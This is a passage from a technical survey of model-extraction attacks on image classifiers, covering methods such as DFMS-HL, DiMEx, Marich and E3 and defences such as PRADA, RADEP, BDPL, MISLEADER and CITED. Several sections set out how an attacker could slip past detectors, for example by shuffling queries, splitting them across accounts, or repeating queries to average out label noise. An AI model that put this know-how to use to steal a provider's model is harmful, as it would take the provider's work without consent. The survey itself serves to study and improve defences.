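Photographs from 40 classes add between 5 and 10 percentage points. The gain is much larger on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 target and 10 million queries, where the copy reached 43.56% with drawn shapes as the proxy pictures and 72.83% with CIFAR-10 photographs.

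Real photographs are not always more useful than drawn shapes. Photographs from only ten classes did slightly worse than drawn shapes against the ResNet-18 target. On CIFAR-10, photographs of faces gave 85.82% and photographs of house numbers gave 84.83%, about the same as drawn shapes. The 40 "unrelated" classes are also more closely related than the term implies, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same collection and differ mainly in what the pictures show.

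Using proxy pictures to train a generator works much better than querying the target with them directly. When Liu and colleagues queried a CIFAR-10 classifier with faces, their copy reached only 18.4% accuracy, even with soft labels. In DFMS-HL, the class-balance loss makes the generator alter its face-like images until they cover all ten classes. Sanyal and colleagues also report that Knockoff Nets, an earlier attack that queries the target with public pictures and receives soft labels, reached 65.70% against AlexNet with the 40 classes and 46.60% with ten. DFMS-HL reached 76.02% and 71.36%, though its large query budget probably accounts for some of the difference.

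Choosing queries better can provide part of the benefit of real images. DisGUIDE, the attack with two substitutes, reached 62.04% on CIFAR-100 with the same number of queries and no real images. That closes 18 of the 29 points between DFMS-HL's results with and without real images, although DisGUIDE's choice of queries may account for only part of the gain.

None of this applies directly to QEDG's much smaller budgets. DFMS-HL uses 100,000 queries just to prepare its generator and substitute model, more than three times QEDG's entire budget on CIFAR-10.

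### Prompting a diffusion model with class names

Some attacks use pretrained image generators. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little at each step until a picture emerges, and a text prompt steers the result. *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Stable Diffusion, a widely available diffusion model, with prompts such as "a photo of a church".

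In the experiments, the attacker generated 200,000 images per dataset and shrank them to the target's input size. The attacker first trains the copy on these images, using the class named in each prompt as the label, which requires no queries. The attacker then sends the target a small selection of images, balanced across the classes, and fine-tunes the copy on the hard labels it returns.

The table compares the results with those of DisGUIDE, the strongest generator attack tested. The target is a ResNet-34 in every row. ImageNette and ImageSquawk are ten-class subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Tiny-ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with smaller pictures and 200 classes.

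| Dataset | Queries | Target | DisGUIDE | Diffusion attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 93.92% | 12.57% | 81.51% |
| ImageNette | 1,000 | 92.26% | 11.31% | 69.97% |
| ImageSquawk | 30 | 92.47% | 11.53% | 73.64% |
| CIFAR-100 | 150,000 | 79.89% | 1.27% | 60.51% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200,000 | 64.55% | 0.65% | 45.97% |

Very little of this accuracy comes from the target. On CIFAR-10, the copy had reached 80.6% before the first query, and the 5,000 labels added about one point. On ImageSquawk, 30 hard labels carry at most 100 bits of information. An attacker could present the same pretrained network as a copy of any classifier for these classes. The results show that someone with a diffusion model may not need to steal a classifier of everyday objects, but they are weak evidence of how well the attack copies a particular target. Measuring agreement on the images that the target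 misclassifies would be a better test.

DisGUIDE's results are close to chance because the query budgets are far too small for it. When Shi and colleagues gave the older attacks 500,000 queries on CIFAR-10, the best was still 32.3 points behind.

Shi and colleagues' ablation without pretraining gives a fairer idea of how useful realistic queries are. Trained only on the target's labels, the copy reached 47.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 queries and 43.4% on CIFAR-100 with 150,000. QEDG reached 43.86% on CIFAR-10 with 30,000 queries and 22.32% on CIFAR-100 with 200,000. Both experiments used a ResNet-18 to copy a ResNet-34, but the targets were trained separately and the training routines differed, so the comparison is rough. The results still suggest that pictures of the right objects are considerably better queries than QEDG's images when the goal is accuracy.

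The transfer results also suggest that attackers can make adversarial examples without boundary queries. With 150,000 hard-label queries on CIFAR-10 and a pixel limit of 8/255, untargeted BIM images made on the diffusion-based copy fooled the target 70.79% of the time, compared with 55.43% for DFTA. In targeted attacks the rates were 70.72% and 29.76%. But the DFTA paper reports untargeted rates of 98% or more on CIFAR-10 with the same pixel limit, so the rerun may understate DFTA's performance.

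Shi and colleagues also found that accuracy and transfer rate can move in opposite directions. The transfer rate rose during the first five passes through the pretraining pictures and then gradually fell, while accuracy kept improving. Later, more queries raised both. One explanation is that the copy learns what cats and trucks look like in Stable Diffusion's pictures during pretraining, but needs the target's labels to learn where the target's boundaries are. For an attacker who wants adversarial examples, those labels matter more than the small gain in accuracy suggests.

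### Searching for pictures that make the target uncertain

An attacker can also search a diffusion model's pictures for ones near the target's boundary. Thesia and Suthar (2026), in *DiMEx*, do this to avoid what they call the cold start, the early phase in which an untrained generator wastes queries on noise. Stable Diffusion builds each picture from a latent code, a compressed description that consists of 16,384 numbers in the version they used. That is too many to search directly, so the attacker searches over a much shorter list $\theta$ and converts it into a latent code with a fixed random matrix $A$. The goal is to find

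$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\; H\big(T(G(A\theta))\big)$$

where $G$ is now the diffusion model, $T$ gives the target's probabilities and $H$ is their entropy. The search repeats four steps:

1. A Gaussian process, a statistical model fitted to the earlier results, predicts the target's entropy for untried values of $\theta$ and how reliable each prediction is. The attacker uses these predictions to pick the next value.
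2. The attacker converts this value into a latent code and makes a cloud of slightly altered codes around it.
3. Stable Diffusion turns the codes into pictures, and the attacker sends them to the target.
4. The attacker stores the pictures with the target's answers and updates the Gaussian process with the measured entropy.

At the end, the copy trains on the stored answers. The clouds are meant to help it learn where the boundary lies around each uncertain image. Thesia and Suthar measured agreement with a ResNet-34 target and compared DiMEx with DFME, which trains its generator from scratch. Each table cell lists DiMEx first and DFME second. All results are for hard labels.

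| Dataset | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 52.1% / 35.6% | 81.5% / 75.2% | 92.4% / 94.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.5% / 25.1% | 68.9% / 62.3% | 83.1% / 85.2% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 55.4% / 38.2% | 86.3% / 82.1% | 96.1% / 97.2% |
| STL-10 | 45.2% / 12.4% | 71.4% / 35.6% | 80.8% / 79.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.0% / 5.0% | 45.0% / 18.0% | 59.4% / 40.0% |

DiMEx leads by 15 to 33 points at 2,000 queries, but DFME overtakes it on three of the five datasets by 100,000 queries. Realistic images seem to help most at the start. Once a generator has learned from enough queries, images made for the specific target model can be at least as useful.

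Thesia and Suthar's figures for DFME are surprisingly high. On CIFAR-10, Shi and colleagues got only chance-level accuracy from DFME with 5,000 queries, and Pei and colleagues got 12.35% with 250,000. Thesia and Suthar started their target models from weights pretrained on ImageNet. If the copies started from similar weights, they would need far fewer labels, which could explain part of the difference.

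With hard labels, the Gaussian process can't guide DiMEx's search. A single label without probabilities always has an entropy of zero, so the process receives the same value everywhere. The attacker could instead measure how mixed the labels are within a cloud, but the published formula doesn't do this. DiMEx's hard-label results may therefore come mostly from using realistic images rather than from querying close to the decision boundary.

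The soft-label results fit this reading. At 2,000 queries on CIFAR-10, switching from hard to soft labels raised agreement by 16.8 points for DiMEx but by only 5.8 for Knockoff Nets, which doesn't search for uncertain images. DiMEx also gained more than Knockoff Nets on the other four datasets. If soft labels would otherwise help both attacks equally, the search accounts for about 11 points of DiMEx's gain on CIFAR-10 at 2,000 queries and about one point at 100,000.

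In *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) move generated pictures toward the target's boundary by adding noise. The attacker asks an image generator such as DALL-E for pictures of each class and discards those that the target puts in a different class. The attacker then picks a picture, makes several copies with different faint random noise and queries the target with them. If every copy keeps its class, the attacker stores them all and repeats the step with stronger noise, stopping as soon as a copy changes class.

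This method can work with hard labels, since it only checks whether the class changes. But random noise rarely points toward the nearest boundary, so it may have to be strong enough to make the image unrealistic before the class changes.

### Whether a pretrained generator counts as data-free

All three papers call their attacks data-free or say they use no real data. This is loosely true, because the attacker never has the target's training data. Thesia and Suthar also rule out proxy data that resembles it. But a diffusion model has learned from huge numbers of real pictures and can produce new ones on request. Ye and colleagues give this as the reason their attack should work. They note that DALL-E's development involved 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, and they expect such a collection to cover whatever the target was trained on.

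These attacks aren't data-free under the stricter definition, which excludes any other real data, because the information in their queries comes from photographs, even though the attacker holds none. Zhu and colleagues use the term even more loosely. They call an attack that sends 100,000 ImageNet photographs data-free because the photographs don't come from the target's own dataset. ImageNet contains many cats, dogs and trucks, which are also CIFAR-10 classes.

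Whether the attack would work on an unusual task matters more than what it is called. Someone who can prompt for "a photo of a truck" could also download photographs of trucks, so for everyday objects a diffusion model mainly saves effort. For a rare disease or a specialized industrial part, the web may have too few pictures for either approach. Thesia and Suthar use medical and industrial images to explain why attackers need data-free methods, but they test DiMEx on house numbers, traffic signs and everyday objects. An attacker who relies on prompts also needs to know what the classes mean, whereas QEDG can work with a service that returns only "class 3".

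### Closeness among real pictures

To separate closeness from realism, an experiment has to draw all its queries from the same pictures and change only the rule for choosing them. Karmakar and Basu (2023), in *Marich*, report such a comparison. Their attack chooses queries from a public dataset, receives hard labels, and combines closeness with two other criteria:

1. **Uncertainty:** The attacker keeps the pictures for which the copy's prediction has the highest entropy.
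2. **Variety:** For each of these, the attacker computes how the entropy would change with each pixel. The attacker groups the pictures by these gradients and keeps the ones closest to the centres of the groups.
3. **Mismatch:** The attacker finds earlier queries on which the copy fits the target's label worst, and keeps the new candidates that most resemble them.

The attacker sends the remaining pictures to the target, retrains the copy and starts again. Karmakar and Basu compared Marich with random selection, the k-center rule and three rules that use only the copy's uncertainty. The margin rule picks the pictures where the top class leads the runner-up by the least, and the confidence rule picks those where the top class has the lowest probability.

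In two of the tests, the target and the copy are linear classifiers of MNIST digits, and the queries are either handwritten letters or CIFAR-10 photographs. In the other two, the target is a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and the queries are ImageNet photographs.

| Selection rule | MNIST, letters (1,863 queries) | MNIST, photographs (959) | CIFAR-10, small network as copy (8,429) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 as copy (8,429) |
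|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.91% | 69.18% | 40.66% | 70.49% |
| Smallest margin | 52.60% | 77.93% | 41.27% | 70.66% |
| Lowest confidence | 51.97% | 73.78% | 42.05% | 70.26% |
| Highest entropy | 49.37% | 79.09% | 40.11% | 69.92% |
| k-center | 47.62% | 56.26% | 37.21% | 70.67% |
| Marich | 73.98% | 81.06% | 56.11% | 71.65% |

For the linear classifiers, choosing uncertain pictures adds between 2.5 and 9.9 points over random selection. This fits the theory, in which queries close to a flat boundary greatly reduce the number of labels needed. For copies of a deep network on CIFAR-10, the same three selection rules change accuracy by between -0.6 and +1.4 points, which is within the variation between runs.

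Marich did much better with the small network, where it beat random selection by 15 points. Its uncertainty step can't explain this lead, since selecting by entropy alone did no better than random selection. The lead must come from the other two steps or from the combination of all three, much as QEDG's harmony loss helped only when used with the other parts. The ResNet-18 copy started from pretrained weights that already encode many useful features, which may explain why even random queries brought it to 70% and Marich added only about a point.

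The test is limited evidence about QEDG because a selection rule can only choose the most uncertain photographs in the collection. These may still be some distance from the boundary, and a generator could get closer. The test also used only one query budget, and closeness to the boundary might matter more after the copy has learned the easier parts of the task.

### How much depends on training

Zhu and colleagues get better copies from photographs with hardly any selection. Their attack, E3, compares ImageNet's class names with the target's and picks more photographs from the ImageNet classes with similar names. On CIFAR-10, this improved accuracy by only 0.37 points over choosing ImageNet photographs at random.

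Most of the design concerns training. To save computing time, the copy first trains on small, randomly cropped versions of the photographs and switches to full-size ones only near the end. Once the attacker starts using the copy, its last layer also adjusts to the new images it receives, but this added less than 0.1 points on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

The change with the clearest benefit is temperature scaling, which makes the target's probabilities less extreme. If $p_k$ is the target's probability for class $k$, the softened version at temperature $\tau$ is

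$$p_k^{(\tau)} = \frac{p_k^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 10, probabilities of 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005 become 0.44, 0.29 and 0.26. The copy then has to match the small differences between the unlikely classes, rather than learning little beyond the top class. Zhu and colleagues prove that the attacker can compute the softened probabilities from the returned ones, without seeing the target's raw scores.

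E3 was compared with several other attacks on a ResNet-34 target. CloudLeak and SPSG alter public photographs slightly to make the target less certain, so their queries are both realistic and close to the decision boundary.

| Attack | Images | Queries on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | generated from noise | 20 million | 31.18% | 5.29% |
| IDEAL | generated from noise | 250,000 | 62.26% | 17.10% |
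| CloudLeak | altered photographs | 500,000 | 85.48% | 48.82% |
| SPSG | altered photographs | 5 million | 85.47% | 57.80% |
| Marich | selected photographs | 100,000 | 88.85% | 69.98% |
| E3 | photographs chosen mostly at random | 100,000 | 94.01% | 72.34% |

All four attacks that use photographs beat both attacks that generate images from noise, by at least 23 points on CIFAR-10 and 31 on CIFAR-100. The size of the gap is uncertain, because DFME's own paper reports 88.1% on CIFAR-10 with the same number of queries. Among the attacks that use photographs, the ones that move the photographs toward the boundary did worst, despite having the largest query budgets. E3's choice of queries doesn't explain its lead, because random photographs would have done nearly as well.

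The training routine can even matter more than the source of the images. In a separate test, Knockoff Nets queried the same target with 50,000 images from the target's own task and reached 91.28%, less than E3 reached with ImageNet images. E3 reached 95.62% with the same task images.

An attacker who receives only hard labels can't use temperature scaling, because a label that gives one class a probability of 1 and the rest 0 is the same at any temperature. E3's results therefore don't show how well randomly chosen photographs would work in QEDG's setting. Marich's comparison is closer to that setting. Its copies trained on 8,429 random photographs reached 40.66% accuracy when they started from scratch and 70.49% when they started from pretrained weights.

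## How defenders detect or blunt boundary queries

Many defences against model stealing alter the probabilities a service returns but keep the top class the same. *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (2021) points out that these defences have no effect on an attacker who uses only the top class. Suppose a target gives a picture probabilities of 0.72 for cat, 0.27 for dog and 0.01 for truck, and the service returns 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40 instead. An attacker who trains on the returned probabilities wrongly learns that the picture looks a lot like a truck, but the top class is still cat.

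*MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests three probability-altering defences against DFME, an attack that uses soft labels, and DFMS-HL, one that uses hard labels. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 copy on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Copy made by DFME (soft labels) | Copy made by DFMS-HL (hard labels) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.36% | 84.67% |
| Random changes | 84.28% | 84.02% |
| P-poison | 78.06% | 84.06% |
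| GRAD | 79.33% | 84.28% |

The defences lowered the soft-label attack's accuracy by 3 to 9 percentage points and the hard-label attack's by less than one, which is within the variation between runs. The test may understate their effect on boundary queries. The changes to an image's probabilities could total as much as 1, which is enough to swap the top two classes when they are close. This must have happened occasionally, because random changes lowered the served model's accuracy from 94.91% to 93.98%. DFMS-HL would rarely receive a swapped label because it doesn't look for the boundary. An attacker who queries near the boundary might receive more, unless the defence is designed to preserve the top class.

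### Unusual queries

PRADA, a detector that Juuti, Szyller and colleagues published in 2019, measures the distances between a customer's queries. For ordinary customers, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Early attacks made queries by altering a few starting images, which produced clusters of similar images and distorted the curve. PRADA raises an alarm when a statistical test shows that the distances no longer fit a bell curve.

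According to *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, PRADA works only against attackers who alter or combine existing samples. PRADA may detect DFHL-RS and BAM, since both send many altered versions of the same images. QEDG sends each generated image once, and its diversity loss penalizes similar images, so PRADA could easily miss it. There appears to be no published test of this.

Other detectors flag inputs that don't resemble the served model's training data. They should work well against QEDG, whose images look nothing like photographs. Cheng and colleagues argue that such detectors are becoming unreliable because models now train on broad public data and attackers may have similar data. Attacks that use diffusion models are also harder to detect this way because their queries look like photographs from the start. But these attacks require a pretrained generator, whereas images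 like QEDG's are easier to make.

*RADEP* (Chakraborty, Ahamed and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector of unfamiliar inputs on four image datasets, and the detector classified between 66% and 86% of queries correctly. All three attacks tested used natural images or altered versions of them, so the test provides little evidence about images generated from noise.

### Scoring hard cases

RADEP itself combines several defences, and one of them is aimed directly at boundary queries. For each query $x$, the service computes a suspicion score:

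$$U(x) = \alpha_1\big(1 - p_{\max}\big) + \alpha_2 H + \alpha_3 (1 - M) + \alpha_4\,\sigma$$

Here $p_{\max}$ is the target's highest probability, $H$ is the entropy of its prediction, $M$ is the lead of the top class over the runner-up, and $\sigma$ is a separate estimate of the model's uncertainty. The weights $\alpha$ come from validation data. The first three terms are all zero when the target gives one class a probability of 1, and they reach their maximum when all classes are equally likely. The images that QEDG's harmony loss favours would therefore get the highest scores, provided the target's probabilities for them are as even as the substitute's.

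RADEP adds random noise to the model's output probabilities, with more noise for higher scores, and may also flip labels. Near the boundary, even a little noise can change the top class, so the noise also affects attackers who see only labels. RADEP also checks for unusual query rates and unusually uniform queries, trains the served model on adversarial examples, and embeds hidden marks that can later identify a copy.

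The table shows the accuracy of hard-label copies on CIFAR-10. DAWN is an earlier defence that changes some of the returned labels.

| Attack | Queries | No defence | DAWN | RADEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JBDA-TR | 100,000 | 42.80% | 35.35% | 30.89% |
| Knockoff Nets | 50,000 | 69.37% | 63.48% | 47.07% |
| CloudLeak | 100,000 | 78.15% | 67.59% | 58.86% |

JBDA-TR and CloudLeak start from a small set of real images and use the substitute to alter them, much as an attacker would craft adversarial examples. They are the closest match to QEDG in these tests, but neither has a generator. Training on adversarial examples alone lowered the accuracy of the JBDA-TR copy only from 42.80% to 42.05%, so nearly all of the 12-point drop must come from the rest of the system.

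The detector may be responding to unfamiliar images as much as to closeness to the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, it classified 88.85% of queries correctly when tested with Knockoff Nets, which sends ordinary images from another dataset, but only 81.90% with JBDA-TR and 80.28% with CloudLeak.

Chakraborty and colleagues say RADEP has little effect on legitimate queries, but they report neither a false-alarm rate nor the served model's accuracy with the defence switched on. False alarms matter because most queries are legitimate. If the detector were right 81.9% of the time for legitimate and malicious queries alike, and one query in a thousand were malicious, it would raise about 220 false alarms for every malicious query it caught.

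### Small budgets and honest borderline inputs

A service can reduce false alarms by judging accounts instead of single queries. Suppose 5% of an ordinary customer's inputs and 50% of an attacker's are borderline. If the service flags any account with at least 20 borderline inputs among its first 100, it will flag about one ordinary customer in ten million and nearly every attacker. QEDG uses 30,000 queries, which is few for an attack but 300 times as many as this test requires.

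Splitting the attack among accounts gives the attacker only limited protection. Even if each account sends only ten queries, a service that flags accounts with at least five borderline inputs would catch 62% of the attacker's accounts and about one ordinary customer in 16,000. A detector can also force the attacker to send more queries, even if it never catches anyone. An attacker who adds ordinary inputs as cover would have to send 300,000 queries in all to keep 15,000 borderline queries at 5% of the total, which is ten times QEDG's budget.

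The weakest assumption in this calculation is that honest customers are all alike. A clinic might send a classifier only the scans its own doctors disagree about, and a factory might use one only for parts that failed an automatic check, so most of their inputs could be borderline. If one customer in a thousand is like this, these customers will cause far more false alarms than chance does. Collecting more queries from them won't help, because those inputs will be borderline too.

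Shen, Seraj and colleagues (2026), in *CITED*, explicitly assume that benign users mostly send inputs the model is confident about. They don't measure how often this holds, which surely varies by service. A provider could check this in its own records before setting a threshold.

Detectors also measure how close queries are to the target's boundary, whereas QEDG is designed to generate queries near the substitute's. The two boundaries may be far apart while the substitute is still a poor copy. If QEDG's harmony loss is a variance of probabilities, its generator may not produce many borderline images. The attack would then be harder to detect by counting borderline queries, but it would also lose whatever advantage those queries offer.

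### Watching the direction of a search

Thesia and Suthar designed a defence, the Hybrid Stateful Ensemble, against their own attack, DiMEx. The defence runs two checks on each query and withholds the prediction if the query fails either one.

- **Agreement:** The service trains several small models on different parts of its data. It flags a query if too few of them give the same class as the main model.
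- **Direction:** The service records the features of a customer's recent queries in the main model's last hidden layer. It flags the customer if successive queries keep moving in a similar direction, as they might during a search for the boundary.

The agreement check resembles how DisGUIDE compares two substitutes to find disputed samples. The check could catch borderline and unnatural images from any source, including QEDG. But an attacker who receives a refusal instead of a label learns that the input is probably borderline or unnatural, and could use this to map the boundary.

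The defence's results against DiMEx on CIFAR-10 were:

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy lost by honest users | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | n/a | 12.4 ms |
| PRADA | 61.2% | 2.1 points | 45.1 ms |
| Agreement check only | 55.4% | 0.8 points | 13.8 ms |
| Direction check only | 41.2% | 0.5 points | 12.9 ms |
| Both checks | 21.6% | 1.4 points | 14.2 ms |

Thesia and Suthar don't define the success rate, and DiMEx is the only attack they tested the defence against. The direction check would probably fail against QEDG. It averages the cosine between successive steps $v_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$, where $h_t$ is the feature vector of query $t$. Thesia and Suthar expect an average of about 0 for honest customers, but independent queries give a lower value. If $V$ is the total variance of the features, then

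$$\mathbb{E}[v_t\cdot v_{t+1}] = \mathbb{E}\big[(h_t-h_{t-1})\cdot(h_{t+1}-h_t)\big] = -V, \qquad \mathbb{E}\lVert v_t\rVert^2 = 2V$$

so the cosine averages about -0.5. A step toward an unusual image tends to be followed by a step back. QEDG's generator makes each batch of 256 images from independent random noise, so within a batch its queries should also score about -0.5. The check has no direction to detect unless the attacker's queries depend on each other in order, and an attacker could remove most of that dependence by shuffling them.

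The same reasoning makes the result against DiMEx surprising, because DiMEx sends clouds of randomly altered pictures, and successive pictures within a cloud are also independent of each other. Only the moves from one cloud to the next depend on the search.

### Wrong labels near the boundary

A service can also return unreliable labels where they would be most useful to an attacker. Zheng, Ye and colleagues proposed this in 2019 for classifiers with two classes, under the name boundary differentially private layer (BDPL). The service defines a zone around its decision boundary, answers normally outside it, and flips each label inside it with a fixed probability. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) gives this probability as

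$$q = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\sqrt{e^{2\varepsilon}-1}}{2+2e^{\varepsilon}}$$

where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more noise. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the value in the tests by Zheng and colleagues, $q$ is about 0.465. The *Framework* paper puts it at 0.48, which doesn't match its own formula.

The guarantee concerns pairs of inputs inside the zone. Solving the formula for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\frac{(1-q)^2+q^2}{2q(1-q)} = e^{\varepsilon}$$

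At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, two returned labels match with probability 50.25% if the true labels match and 49.75% if they differ. An attacker who compares two answers therefore learns almost nothing about whether the boundary runs between the two inputs.

This protection weakens if the service draws fresh noise for every query. Each label is right 53.5% of the time, so the attacker can repeat a query and take the majority label. About 1,100 repeats make the majority right 99% of the time. At that rate, QEDG's 30,000 queries would cover fewer than 30 different images, so the noise would still seriously hinder an attacker with so few queries, though one with millions can average it out.

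Yan and colleagues attacked BDPL with query flooding, according to *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing. *Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (2020) reports an extraction rate of nearly 90% against BDPL when the attacker makes many queries. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) proposes estimating how much a customer has already extracted and adding more noise as the estimate rises. Early queries therefore receive little noise, which helps honest customers but also attackers who need few queries.

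A simpler remedy is to store the answer to each input and return it whenever that input is repeated. *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023) reports that BDPL can't withstand the later attack without such a store. With the store, repeating a query gives the attacker no new information, so the repeated-query theorem of Pei and colleagues doesn't apply. But the service must also give the same answer to nearly identical inputs. Otherwise, an image with one invisible pixel change would count as new and receive fresh noise.

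Even if the target always gives the same answer to the same input, its boundary may be easy to estimate. Suppose inputs are numbers, the target switches from "cat" to "dog" at 4, and labels are unreliable between 3.9 and 4.1. An attacker who finds where the answers become inconsistent can place the boundary in the middle of that range. The edges of the unreliable zone are much harder to find when the inputs are images and the boundary is curved, and fine details of the boundary inside the zone may stay hidden.

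According to the *Framework* paper, BDPL was tested with logistic regression and neural networks on Mushroom and Adult, two tabular datasets. Images are harder because a deep network's boundary has no simple formula, so the service can't easily tell which inputs are in the zone. Pixel distance also works poorly as a measure, because ordinary image classifiers have adversarial examples very close to most photographs. Even a narrow zone could include most honest users' inputs, and nearly half of those would get the wrong label. A zone based on the target's confidence would avoid this.

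*Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu, 2026) tests a similar defence against an attacker who searches for the boundary. The target model predicts the costs of several options and returns only the best decision. The paper proves that a classifier that returns only its top class is a special case of this setup. The attacker repeatedly fits a substitute to the decisions so far, then queries inputs near the substitute's boundaries. This is QEDG's basic idea without a generator. In the paper's experiments, it produced a more accurate copy than a method that didn't adapt its queries.

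The defence randomizes decisions only where the predicted costs are close to a boundary. Honest users lose little there because the best two options have almost the same predicted cost. The same holds for a classifier with well-calibrated probabilities. If it gives cat 0.52 and dog 0.48, returning "dog" lowers the expected accuracy for that image by four percentage points. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that the average loss to users is at most proportional to the width of the zone where decisions are randomized.

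A proof also establishes a minimum error for the attacker's copy, but it only covers attackers who treat the altered decisions as correct, not those who recognize the zone and ignore the answers inside it. The main results are for linear models, so it's unclear how well the defence would protect an image classifier from QEDG.

### Training the served model to resist copying

MISLEADER replaces the target with a new model that is meant to be equally accurate but harder to copy. During training, the defender simulates an attacker. If $d$ is the served model, $s$ the simulated copy, $x$ the training images and $\tilde{x}$ altered versions of them, the objective is

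$$\min_{d}\,\max_{s}\;\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(T(x), d(x))\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\big[\mathcal{L}(s(\tilde{x}), d(\tilde{x}))\big]$$

The first term keeps the served model close to the original target $T$ on normal images. The second rewards it when the copy fails to match its answers on altered images, such as cropped, flipped, distorted or recoloured ones. Training alternates between teaching the copy to imitate the served model for a few steps and updating the served model to increase the copy's errors.

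The defender trains three networks this way, each with a different architecture, and averages their probabilities. An attacker usually gets a better copy when the substitute has the target's architecture, but a single substitute network can't match the architecture of all three.

Cheng and colleagues tested MISLEADER against DFMS-HL with 8 million queries on CIFAR-10 and 10 million on CIFAR-100. The table shows the copy's accuracy without and with the defence.

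| Copy's architecture | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 84.67% → 71.04% | 72.57% → 55.82% |
| MobileNetV2 | 79.28% → 67.46% | 62.71% → 46.03% |
| DenseNet-121 | 68.87% → 60.43% | 63.58% → 45.82% |

The copies lose 8 to 14 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 17 on CIFAR-100, but a copy with 71% accuracy is still useful. Copies made with DFME, which uses output probabilities, lose 35 to 47 points on CIFAR-10. One likely reason for the difference is that the simulated copy trains on whole probability distributions, so the served model learns to obscure information that a hard-label attacker never receives.

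MISLEADER is not clearly better than earlier defences against hard-label attacks. On CIFAR-10, an earlier defence called ACT limited the ResNet-18 copy to 73.93% accuracy, and the 2.9-point difference from MISLEADER's result is about the size of the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, another called DNF did better than MISLEADER, limiting the copy to 52.98% rather than 55.82%.

The defense slightly improved accuracy for honest users, from 94.91% to 95.46% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.71% to 78.15% on CIFAR-100. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gain to combining several models. The defense requires more computation, since the provider has to train three networks and run all of them on every query.

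MISLEADER is neither trained nor tested against an attacker that searches for the decision boundary. Its simulated attacker has no generator and learns only from altered training images, which may be very different from QEDG's images. DFMS-HL keeps its images close to a set of proxy images and uses over 250 times as many queries as QEDG on CIFAR-10. MISLEADER might make an attack with few queries fail completely, or it might have little effect if the attack's images are very unlike those used in training.

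A theorem in the paper puts an upper limit on how much worse a copy performs on real images than on generated ones. The limit rises with the distance between the two kinds of image, so a greater distance allows a larger error but doesn't force one. The theorem therefore doesn't show that increasing the distance makes copying harder, although Cheng and colleagues interpret it that way.

### Proving theft afterwards

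If an owner can't prevent copying, they may still want to prove that a model was copied from theirs. CITED does this for graph neural networks, which classify items in a network, such as papers linked by citations. The owner selects items near the model's decision boundary and records the labels the model gives them. This set is called the signature. To test a suspicious model, the owner queries it on the same items and measures how often the labels match. Independently trained models tend to differ near the boundary, so a high match rate suggests copying.

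The signature requires no change to the served model, so it doesn't affect honest users. Watermarking requires training the model to give planned answers to special inputs, which can reduce its accuracy. A copy may also lack the watermark if the attacker never sends similar inputs.

Shen and colleagues choose boundary items with a score that is supposed to combine the top class's lead over the second with the entropy of the prediction. As printed, the formula subtracts the highest raw score from the second highest and replaces negative results with zero, so the lead term is always zero. The score then depends only on entropy and favours items where many classes tie. A further step adds items that resemble the selected ones or whose neighbours belong to other classes.

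One experiment compared 15 copies with 15 independent models on each of seven datasets, using only class labels. A randomly chosen copy matched the signature better than a randomly chosen independent model 75.7% to 99.9% of the time, where chance is 50%. The best result for any of three watermarking methods was 70.5%. An owner would need stronger evidence than the 75.7% result to accuse a competitor.

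The attacker trained these copies on the target's raw class scores, which give much more information about its boundary than labels do, so this wasn't a hard-label attack, even though the test compares only labels. The design also relies on the claim that attackers query near the boundary because it gives them better copies. Shen and colleagues take this claim from earlier work and say that their experiments confirm it, but the questions they set for their main experiments are about the served model's accuracy, the signature's reliability and the contribution of its parts.

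If the claim holds, an attacker who queries near the boundary faces a trade-off, because a copy that matches the target more closely there is easier to identify as a copy. QEDG's copies may be too poor for this to matter. On CIFAR-10, its copy agrees with the target far less often than two good, independently trained classifiers would agree with each other.

To prove theft, the owner must also find the copy and query it. The owner can do this if the thief sells a competing service. The attacker that Pei and colleagues consider wants a copy only to craft adversarial examples, and can keep it private.
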